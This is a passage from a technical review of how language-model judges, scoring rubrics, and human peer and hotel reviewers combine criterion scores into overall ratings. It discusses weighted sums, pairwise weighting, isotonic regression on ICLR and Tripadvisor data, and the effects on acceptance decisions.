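On some data the weighted sum did worse than the judge's overall verdict. In many JudgeBench pairs, one response is correct and the other wrong. Kimi K3's own verdicts matched 93.5% of the labels there, while the weighted sum of its attribute scores matched 80.5%. Qwen3.5-4B fell from 81.2% to 66.2%. Some weak judges improved, so the average loss was only 2.4 points. A strong judge may be able to tell which answer is right by working through the problem as a whole, which 87 separate comparisons don't capture. The 87 weights were also fitted on only 463 pairs, about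 five per attribute, far fewer than Dawes recommended.

Cao and colleagues also compared new weights with fine-tuning, which trains the language model itself on the same labels. The table gives the percentage of 11,765 test pairs on which each method matched the label. The smaller training set had 256 pairs from each dataset, and the full one had 35,156 pairs in total.

| Judge | Unchanged | New weights, 256 per dataset | Fine-tuned, 256 per dataset | New weights, all data | Fine-tuned, all data |
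|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8 | 67.8 | 65.7 | 69.5 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7 | 70.8 | 66.4 | 71.6 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8 | 72.5 | 71.0 | 74.3 | 75.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.9 | 70.2 | 64.8 | 72.0 | 68.5 |

With few labels, the weighted sum did better than fine-tuning for all four judges. With all the data, fine-tuning did better for three of the four, by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Cao and colleagues suggest that fixed weights may miss interactions between attributes, or trade-offs that depend on the request.

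The comparison doesn't test this, though it is plausible. A fine-tuned judge reads the responses again, so it can also use the size of a difference, pick up properties outside the list of 87, and correct its own mistakes about attributes. Cao and colleagues fitted only linear models and left context-dependent or non-linear weights to future work. A more direct test would be to fit boosted trees to the same 87 scores, as the PRISM reanalysis did with its text features.

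Most of the 87 attributes add little to prediction accuracy. When Cao and colleagues refitted the model using only the six attributes with the largest weights for each judge and dataset, accuracy fell by 0.6 to 1.4 points. Giving the judge the same six attributes as written criteria and asking for an overall verdict did worse than refitting for three of the four judges, and about equally well for Qwen3.5-27B. It also made the judges' choices about three points harder to predict from their original attribute scores, so naming the criteria did not make the judges behave more like a weighted sum of them.

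### The human cases

Cao and colleagues also gave 23 of the pairs to seven people. They chose 21 because the language model judges had disagreed about them, and added two as controls. Each person first picked an overall winner and then compared the responses on two or three attributes. On the 21 disputed pairs, two people picked the same winner 57.6% of the time but agreed on 92.8% of the attribute comparisons.

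The gap is large, but the pairs and attributes were not a random sample. Cao and colleagues picked cases in which the differences between the responses were easy to inspect, and asked about only 55 combinations of pair and attribute. People naturally tend to agree about an attribute on which the responses clearly differ. They also gave their overall verdict first, which may have influenced their answers about attributes. In the two control pairs, people always agreed on the winner but agreed on attributes only 84.7% of the time.

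Cao and colleagues say these cases show that the pattern occurs in people, but not how common it is. The study is also much too small to fit weights for each person, so it can't show whether the seven raters were adding up the same attributes with different weights or combining them in some other way.

### Does scoring criteria separately bring judges closer to people?

A rubric that adds up points is also an additive model, but its author chooses the weights instead of estimating them by regression. Teachers call scoring by separate criteria analytic scoring, as opposed to holistic scoring.

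In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) tested whether language model judges are more reliable when they score one attribute at a time. They used GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to judge student essays and responses to instructions, and measured agreement with human scores by Kendall's tau, which compares how two raters order pairs of essays. It is 1 if they always agree on the order and 0 if agreements and disagreements are equally common.

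The table shows results for argumentative essays. The first two rows compare overall marks from humans and the judge. The others compare human and model scores on one criterion at a time, averaged over five criteria: ideas, organisation, word choice, sentence fluency and conventions.

| What the judge scored | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, with the original rubric's examples | 0.437 | 0.576 |
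| Overall quality, with three examples | 0.387 | 0.571 |
| Five criteria, one request each | 0.449 | 0.539 |
| Five criteria, all in one request | 0.439 | 0.520 |
| Five criteria, one request each, with examples and context | 0.535 | 0.520 |

Scoring separate criteria made little difference for GPT-4o until the researchers added examples and context. Llama's agreement with the human marks was highest when it gave a single overall mark. On another set of essays, GPT-4o's overall marks agreed with the human marks at a tau of 0.695, so the essay task affected agreement more than any of the changes in this table. Over the whole study, Huynh and colleagues found that examples and context tended to raise agreement and more complex rubrics tended to lower it.

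A researcher has to combine separate scores before comparing them with an overall mark. For the essays, Huynh and colleagues counted one as better only if it scored at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. This rule, called Pareto dominance, requires no weights. An essay that dominates another also has the higher total under any positive weights, but often neither essay dominates. For example, an essay with four 5s and a 3 does not dominate an essay with five 4s, although its total is 23 against 20. Huynh and colleagues report that conservative rules like this one tended to lower agreement with human scores. That drop comes from not allowing trade-offs between criteria, and doesn't show that the separate scores lack information about overall quality.

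In the essay data, the overall mark and the five separate criteria also cover different things. The guidelines for the overall mark told graders to ignore conventions such as spelling, which are one of the five criteria, and mentioned awareness of the audience, which is not among them. No choice of weights could therefore make the five scores reproduce the overall mark exactly. The instruction data avoid this problem because the same set of experts gave each response an overall mark out of five and answered yes-or-no questions about the same instructions. Huynh and colleagues ranked these responses by the share of "yes" answers, which weights every question equally.

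### How minor criteria outvote an essential one

Rubrics for AI responses often use the same arithmetic. The judge marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0), and the score is the weighted sum of the marks, with weights that add up to 1.

*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of France. One response correctly answers Paris. The other is wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing. If a rubric has three equally weighted criteria, one each for the right answer, the heading and the closing, the correct response gets 1/3 and the wrong one 2/3, even if the rubric's author thinks the right answer matters most.

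Giving the essential criterion more weight helps, but the wrong response can still win if it meets enough minor criteria. If the essential criterion has three times the weight of each minor one, a correct response that meets only the essential criterion beats a wrong one that meets two minor criteria, 0.6 to 0.4, but loses to one that meets four, 3/7 to 4/7. Meeting the essential criterion guarantees a higher score than missing it only if its weight exceeds the sum of all the others, as in the earlier example with weights of 125, 25, 5 and 1. This is harder to ensure when there are many minor criteria.

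Overlapping criteria cause a similar error. In another of Yang and colleagues' examples, one response explains the benefits and drawbacks of longer hours, and a less informative one makes a recommendation that satisfies three criteria with nearly the same meaning. If the rubric also has one criterion for benefits and one for drawbacks, the less informative response wins 3/5 to 2/5, because the rubric's author has unintentionally tripled the weight on recommendations. Once a response has earned the first of the three marks, the other two should add nothing. This is an interaction between criteria, but a weighted sum can reproduce it by splitting one criterion's weight among the three, provided that responses always earn all three marks or none.

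No choice of weights can capture other interactions, such as the effect of polish in the earlier invented table. Rubric authors can avoid some of these problems by writing different criteria for each request, so that warmth appears in the rubric for a condolence letter but not in the one for a tax question.

### Choosing the weights

Yang and colleagues had a language model choose the weights by comparing criteria two at a time. For each pair, the model picked the criterion that mattered more for the request, or neither. They ran each comparison with the criteria in both orders and accepted a preference only if the two answers matched. The preferred criterion then counts as α times as important as the other, where α is a fixed number above 1. If no preference was accepted, the two criteria count equally.

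These ratios form a table with a row and a column for each criterion. If they are consistent, the ratio between any two weights matches the table exactly. In the capital of France example with α = 3, correctness is three times as important as each of the other two criteria, so the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If the model rates A as more important than B, B than C, and C than A, no weights can match all the ratios. Yang and colleagues then use a compromise from a 1977 method by Thomas Saaty, the principal eigenvector of the table. This is the set of weights whose proportions don't change when multiplied by the table. If the ratios are too inconsistent, they also have the model compare the criteria again.

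They tested the weights on six benchmarks by checking how often the response with the higher total was labelled as better. Every method used the same criteria and marks. One rival method assigned each criterion a coarse importance level, and another reduced the weight of criteria whose marks were correlated.

| Benchmark | Equal weights | Importance levels | Less weight for correlated criteria | Pairwise comparisons |
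|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 78.2% | 78.0% | 79.5% |
| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 60.4% | 61.0% | 61.2% |
| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 76.3% | 77.2% | 78.3% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 76.9% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5% | 81.6% | 81.5% | 81.8% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0% | 74.6% | 74.4% | 76.2% |

Pairwise comparisons improved on equal weights by 2.6 points on average, and the importance levels alone by 1.5. Asking a model to assign numerical weights to all the criteria at once gained only 0.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues chose α and the threshold for repeating the comparisons separately for each benchmark, which may have favoured their method. However, they report that its average accuracy on four of the benchmarks stayed above that of the strongest competing method for every α they tried from 2 upwards.

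Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that the choice of criteria matters more than the way their scores are added up. They also kept the criteria and marks fixed, and compared four ways of adding up the marks. One was a flat weighted sum, and another grouped the criteria into a tree and added up the scores within branches first. The other two applied the same kind of correction for correlated criteria to the flat and tree versions. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, the flat sum was the most accurate (73.2%), and the others scored between 72.2% and 72.6%. With Llama 3.1 405B, the flat sum scored 73.0%, the corrected flat sum 73.3%, and both tree versions 71.3%.

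The two results are compatible because the studies' simplest methods differ. Qian and colleagues' flat sum already had weights, since a language model had scored each criterion's importance from 1 to 5. Yang and colleagues started from equal weights, and coarse importance levels were enough to get more than half of their average gain. Once a rubric distinguishes essential criteria from minor ones, further adjustments to the weights change few rankings, as the flat maximum predicts. The datasets Qian and colleagues used also had criteria that experts wrote as separate, small requirements, so there may have been less overlap to correct.

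Both studies compared only weighted sums of the attribute scores, so they leave open whether a different kind of rule, such as failing any response whose main claim is false, would work better.

Scoring errors limit all of these methods. Qian and colleagues also edited responses that met every criterion so that they broke exactly one, then had judges check each criterion. DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified the broken criterion without false alarms in 26.8% of cases, and Llama 3.1 405B did so in 33.9%. This measure is strict, since a judge that is right about each criterion 88% of the time, independently, would get all of a ten-criterion rubric right only 28% of the time. Telling the judge which broader quality each criterion belonged to raised DeepSeek's rate to 30.8% and Llama's to 37.3%, so judging a criterion in isolation loses some useful context.

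### When experts write the weights

Experts' weights may also differ from other judgments of what is essential. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, examined expert-written rubrics from GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, and Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks in a computer's command line. For each criterion they asked a panel of five whether it was essential, and calculated

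necessity = (number of "essential" votes − 2.5) / 2.5

Five votes give a necessity score of 1, four give 0.6 and none gives −1. In 10 of 48 rubrics, the rank correlation between these scores and the sizes of the weights was negative, meaning that the panel tended to consider criteria with more weight less essential.

GPT-5.5 played all five experts on the panel, using profiles written for each task, such as a cardiologist or a compliance officer. A negative correlation could therefore mean either that the rubric's author weighted the criteria badly or that the model misunderstood the task. The five personas are also likely to make some of the same mistakes, because they come from one model.

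Even a panel that correctly identified the essential criteria would not settle how many points each one deserves. A report in the wrong language may be useless, but if nearly every response is in the requested language, the rubric's author may prefer to give more points to analysis that distinguishes good reports from mediocre ones. Those weights would rank most responses sensibly but score the rare report in the wrong language far too high.

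Aich and colleagues measure that risk by calculating the highest score a response can get if it fails one criterion that most of the panel considers essential and meets all the others. In the rubric for the capital of France, a response that gets only the capital wrong receives 67% of the points with equal weights and 40% with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If the rubric's author intended a wrong answer to fail, the rubric also needs a separate pass mark.

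## Whether overall scores in peer reviews and hotel ratings are weighted sums

The rubric studies compared weighted sums only with other weighted sums, but Kitch and Shah tested the weighted sum against a much more flexible rule. They used reviews of research papers and hotels in which each reviewer scored several criteria and gave an overall rating. The flexible rule gave a much better description of how people combine criteria, but it predicted individual overall ratings only slightly better.

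### A rule that assumes only a direction

The flexible rule comes from isotonic regression, which assumes only that a higher score on a criterion never lowers the overall rating. Three criteria scored from 1 to 4 give 64 possible combinations, so the rule is a table of 64 predicted ratings. If the average rating for each combination rises with every criterion, the predictions are those averages. If two averages are in the wrong order, least squares replaces both with their common average.

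The invented judge of polished and plain answers gave a plain wrong answer 2, a polished wrong one 1, a plain correct one 4 and a polished correct one 5. If we assume that polish never lowers a rating, the model predicts 1.5 for both wrong answers and the actual ratings for the correct ones. It explains 95% of the variance, compared with 90% for the additive model. It also includes an interaction, since polish adds a point to correct answers and nothing to wrong ones. But it cannot show that polish lowers the rating of a wrong answer, because the method rules that out.

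### Pulling the rule towards a weighted sum

A table with many entries needs many ratings. Some combinations of scores are rare, and the average of three or four ratings is mostly noise. Kitch and Shah therefore choose the table f that minimises

average of (f − rating)² + λ × average of (f − g)²

where g is the weighted sum closest to the table. The first average is over all the ratings and the second over the combinations of scores that occur. When λ is 0, this is ordinary isotonic regression. As λ grows, the table moves closer to a weighted sum, and an infinite λ makes it exactly one.

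The pull is strongest where data are scarce. Suppose one combination has an average rating of 5 and the weighted sum predicts 4. If λ is 1 and the combination has an average share of the reviews, the prediction ends up halfway, at 4.5. With a tenth of that share, it ends up at about 4.1. (This holds the weighted sum fixed and ignores neighbouring entries, which may also constrain the prediction.)

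The researchers choose λ by cross-validation. They fit the table to a random three-quarters of the ratings with each of 20 values of λ, from 0 to infinity, and keep the value that best predicts the remaining quarter. Then they refit the table to all the data.

They prove that if people do use a weighted sum, this method's worst-case error is at most a constant factor larger than that of linear regression. For any other rule in which a better score on a criterion never lowers the overall score, the error shrinks to zero with more ratings, but the guaranteed rate is slow. Halving the guaranteed error takes roughly 8 times as many ratings with three criteria and 64 times as many with six.

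### Reviews at a machine learning conference

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) publishes its reviews. For 2026 there were 75,859 reviews of 19,494 submissions. Each reviewer scored a paper's soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4 and gave an overall rating of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10.

Cross-validation chose a λ of 0, so any pull towards a weighted sum made the predictions worse. The fully linear model had the largest error on the held-out reviews. Kitch and Shah conclude that reviewers reliably do not use a weighted sum. Their simulations support this, because cross-validation chose 0 in only 3.2% of runs when the ratings came from a true weighted sum.

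However, a λ of 0 shows that the departure from a weighted sum is real, but gives little indication of its size. There are about 1,200 reviews for every entry in the table, so the flexible method overfits very little and can predict better even if the true rule is only slightly curved. Cross-validation also chose 0 for the 46,748 reviews from 2025, where the average squared error on held-out reviews was 1.280 for the weighted sum and 1.257 for the flexible method. A typical prediction therefore missed by 1.13 points with the weighted sum and 1.12 with the flexible method.

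In the fitted table for 2026, one more point on a criterion raises a paper's overall rating by about 0.4 when the other two criteria score 1 or 2, and by about 1.2 when they score 3 or 4. For example, raising the contribution score from 2 to 3 adds about a fifth of a step on the rating scale for a paper with 2 for soundness and presentation, but more than half a step for a paper with 3 for both. A weighted sum adds the same amount in both cases, so with a weight of 0.8 on contribution it would overstate the first gain and understate the second, each by about 0.4 points.

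This interaction may disappear if the rating scale is transformed, just as taking logarithms removed the one in an earlier example. Suppose each extra point on any criterion raised the rating by 32%. A point would then add three times as much to the rating of a paper whose other two criteria averaged 3.5 as to one whose other two averaged 1.5, because 1.32⁴ is about 3. The logarithm of the rating would still be a weighted sum of the criteria, and that sum would rank every pair of papers correctly. Kitch and Shah did not test such a model on the reviews. Their result rules out a weighted sum of the criteria on the 0–10 scale, but not an additive model passed through a fixed curve. A floor effect might also contribute, since a paper already near the bottom of the scale has little room to fall.

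The table has no weights, so the researchers measured each criterion's importance by its Shapley value, the average improvement in prediction from adding that criterion, across all orders of adding the three. Contribution accounted for 47% of the predictive power, followed by soundness and then presentation. As in HelpSteer, the same person gave the criterion scores and the overall score, so a halo effect may make the criteria look more predictive than they are.

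### Hotel ratings and noise

Guests on the travel site Tripadvisor rate a hotel from one to five stars overall and on value, rooms, location, cleanliness, service and sleep quality. Kitch and Shah fitted both methods to 80% of the ratings in each dataset, tested them on the rest, and divided the error into two parts. Irreducible error, an estimate of noise, is the smallest error that any rule respecting the direction of the criteria could have on the test ratings. Reducible error is the remainder, an estimate of how far the fitted rule is from the best one.

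| Dataset | Ratings | Total error, weighted sum | Total error, flexible | Reducible error, weighted sum | Reducible error, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, all guests, 2019 | 332,349 | 0.245 | 0.217 | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Hotels, business trips | 197,031 | 0.209 | 0.192 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| Hotels, couples | 302,894 | 0.176 | 0.161 | 0.026 | 0.012 |
| Hotels, families | 371,185 | 0.219 | 0.200 | 0.030 | 0.011 |
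| ICLR 2023 | 13,212 | 1.518 | 1.491 | 0.053 | 0.027 |
| ICLR 2024 | 28,028 | 1.531 | 1.462 | 0.084 | 0.015 |
| ICLR 2025 | 46,748 | 1.280 | 1.257 | 0.030 | 0.007 |
| Robot arm designs | 3,850 | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.079 | 0.079 |

In the first row, the flexible method cuts reducible error by 69% but total error by only 12%. The reductions differ because 0.204 of the weighted sum's total error of 0.245 is noise that neither method can remove. A typical prediction misses by about 0.50 stars with the weighted sum and 0.47 with the flexible method. Guests who give the same scores on all six criteria still give different overall ratings, partly because they must choose a whole number of stars. For example, if the right rating for a stay is 4.5, every guest's rating is off by at least half a star.

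The researchers suspect that linear regression may be good enough for predicting one guest's rating. The 69% matters more for learning what guests value on average, because averaging over many guests reduces noise but not the error from a wrong formula. The average rating of 100 guests with identical criteria scores has a noise variance of about 0.002, far below the weighted sum's reducible error of 0.041.

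In the fitted curves, with the other criteria at three stars, raising service from one star to two has a large effect on the overall rating, and raising it from four to five has almost none. The weighted sum misses this pattern. An additive model with a curve for each criterion could represent it without any interaction, but Kitch and Shah didn't fit one to the hotel data. The other models they compared were a neural network and boosted trees, both restricted so that a higher score never lowers the prediction, with reducible errors of 0.014 and 0.023 in the 2019 data. As in the PRISM reanalysis, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from curves and how much from interactions.

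Smaller datasets rarely show such clear differences. The reductions in reducible error for ICLR 2023 to 2025 look as large as those for hotels, but none is statistically significant. The last row of the table comes from a competition to design an arm for a NASA robot, in which evaluators scored each design's feasibility, novelty and overall quality. The flexible method did no better than a weighted sum there, and cross-validation chose a λ of 8, which pulls the method strongly towards a weighted sum.

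This result doesn't show that those evaluators add up their scores. When the researchers fitted only the 3,042 evaluations by people without expertise in robotics or aerospace, which make up most of the same data, cross-validation chose 0. A choice that changes so much depends heavily on which evaluations fall into the held-out quarter. In simulations where the overall score was the lowest of two weighted criteria, which is very far from a sum, linear regression's error with 50 ratings was only about 1.2 times that of the flexible method, but with 1,000 ratings it was more than 13 times as large. A study of a few hundred AI responses may therefore find that a weighted sum works as well as anything else because the study is too small to detect the difference.

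### What the worst cases prove

Kitch and Shah also prove three theorems about fitting the wrong kind of model. One concerns rankings. Their proof builds on the pattern in this table of overall ratings for papers scored from 1 to 3 on two criteria:

| | Soundness 1 | Soundness 2 | Soundness 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Contribution 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Contribution 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 |

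The rating rises with both criteria, but no additive model can reproduce the order of the ratings. At soundness 2, raising contribution from 1 to 2 raises the rating from 2 to 5. At soundness 1, raising contribution from 2 to 3 raises the rating only from 3 to 4, which is within that range. An additive model gives each contribution step the same size at every soundness level, so the step from 1 to 2 must be larger than the step from 2 to 3. But at soundness 2, raising contribution from 2 to 3 raises the rating from 5 to 8, while at soundness 3, raising it from 1 to 2 raises the rating only from 6 to 7. By the same reasoning, the step from 2 to 3 must be the larger one, which is a contradiction. Rescaling the ratings while preserving their order doesn't help, because the argument uses only that order.

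By repeating this pattern in larger tables, they prove that for some preferences, even the best additive model ranks at least a fixed share of pairs wrongly, however many criteria or levels there are. They describe this as the same order of error as random guessing, but the proof guarantees errors on only about 1 pair in 81, while guessing gets half wrong.

Another theorem covers predicted ratings and applies even to models that include products of criteria. The error it guarantees is similarly small, a typical miss of about 0.15 points on a 0–10 scale when the number of levels is a multiple of four. The actual worst-case errors may be much larger than these bounds, but the proofs don't show that. The theorems also assume that every combination of scores is equally common. In real reviews, a good paper tends to score well on everything, so the difficult comparisons, in which each paper is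 better on one criterion, come up less often.

The theorem about weights is more relevant to real data. Suppose evaluators give a design 1 if it is both feasible and novel, and 0 otherwise, so the two criteria matter equally. Among 300 designs, 100 are both, 100 are neither, 80 are only feasible and 20 are only novel. Least squares gives feasibility a weight of 0.27 and novelty 0.73. Feasible designs in this sample often fail because they aren't novel, which makes feasibility look less important than novelty.

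The fitted weights can even rank the attributes in the wrong order. Suppose evaluators give 0.25 to a design that is only feasible, 0 to one that is only novel, and 1 to one that is both, and that the sample contains no designs that are only novel. Weights of 0.25 on feasibility and 0.75 on novelty then fit every observation perfectly, although the evaluators would choose a design that is only feasible over one that is only novel. Both examples can arise from ordinary preferences when attributes interact and the sample is uneven, as is often the case in datasets of AI responses.

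Kitch and Shah point out that such an error could have affected a study of the robot arm evaluations. The study found that experts in one of the two relevant fields put more weight on novelty than experts in both. Kitch and Shah show that the opposite could be true, but not that it is true.

### How many decisions depend on the reviewer's own rule

If reviewers combine criteria differently, whether a paper is accepted depends partly on who reviews it. Researchers call this commensuration bias. Kitch and Shah measure it as the gap between a reviewer's overall rating and the rating that the fitted table gives for the same criteria scores. In the 2026 reviews, the median gap is about 0.8 points, and 1% of reviews have a gap of more than 3 points.

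To estimate the effect on decisions, they use a simplified conference model from *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia, 2018). It accepts the papers with the highest average ratings, with the cutoff set to match the real acceptance rate of 29%. Replacing every overall rating with the table's rating changed nearly 16% of decisions. If both versions accept the same number of papers, about 8% of submissions go from accepted to rejected and another 8% from rejected to accepted, so more than a quarter of the accepted papers would be different.

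The estimate depends on several assumptions, including that acceptance follows the average rating. In practice, senior reviewers called area chairs make the decisions, and they don't just average the ratings. ICLR (2026) reported in its retrospective that it had changed this stage that year but that acceptance still followed reviewers' opinions much as before, which gives some support to this assumption. A reviewer may also have a good reason to depart from the table, such as a problem that none of the three criteria covers.

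The rating scale probably accounts for some of the 16% too. A reviewer who thinks a paper deserves a 5 must give it a 4 or a 6, but the table's rating can be a 5. Rounding alone would produce an average gap of 0.5 points if the deserved ratings were spread evenly, and the observed average is 0.9. Small gaps matter because many papers are close to the cutoff. Changing one randomly chosen reviewer's rating by a single step would reverse the decision on about 30% of submissions.

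It is also debatable whether the table's rating is fairer. *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* chooses its fitting method by fairness conditions rather than accuracy. One condition, according to *No Agreement Without Loss* (2022), is that a paper should keep its rating if all its reviewers agree on it. Kitch and Shah's replacement doesn't guarantee this, so a paper that every reviewer rated 6 could still lose its place.

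Conferences have used such methods more cautiously. Gouk and Shah's *Mitigating Subjectivity in Peer Review via Artificial Intelligence* describes how the AAAI conference learned one rule in 2022 for turning reviewers' scores on eight criteria into an overall rating. The conference found 177 reviews whose overall rating differed from the rule's by at least 2 points out of 10, and notified the editors responsible for those papers.

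Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, classified 15,899 of the ICLR 2026 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. If that is right, the fitted table partly describes how language models, rather than people, combine criteria.

### What carries over to AI responses

Overall ratings of AI responses are noisy too, so a study that compares formulas should estimate the noise separately, as Kitch and Shah did for hotels, before concluding that a weighted sum is good enough.

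The assumption that more of an attribute never lowers the overall rating carries over only to some attributes. It should hold for correctness, soundness and cleanliness, which are good by definition. It need not hold for verbosity, humour and confidence, and the weights on some of these change sign from one dataset to another. Isotonic regression on such an attribute would fit a flat line wherever more of it lowers the rating, wrongly implying that people are indifferent where they clearly dislike it.

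Whether a table can be fitted also depends on the number of attributes. HelpSteer's four attributes, each scored from 0 to 4, have 625 possible combinations, so the first dataset has an average of about 59 responses per combination. That is probably enough to fit a table, at least for the common combinations. With the 87 attributes that Cao and colleagues gave their judges, almost every pair of responses would have its own combination, so a weighted sum is a practical necessity, whether or not it is right. The method also requires overall ratings, whereas many preference datasets contain only choices between two responses.

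Kitch and Shah also compared human reviewers with language models, using reviews that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B wrote of papers submitted to ICLR in 2024. For the same criteria scores, the overall score from GPT-4o's fitted rule typically differed from the human rule's by 1.0 points out of 10, and the score from Llama's rule differed from it by 2.3. A general difference in leniency could also produce these gaps, so they aren't enough to conclude that the models weigh the criteria differently.

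GPT-4o was also more consistent than people, with an irreducible error of 0.32 compared with 1.25 for human reviewers and 1.14 for Llama. Its reviews all came from one model, whereas the human reviews came from many people. GPT-4o also used a narrower range of criteria scores, which could make its ratings easier to predict. A rule fitted to such a judge may therefore predict that judge's ratings very accurately without being a good guide to how people would rate the same work.
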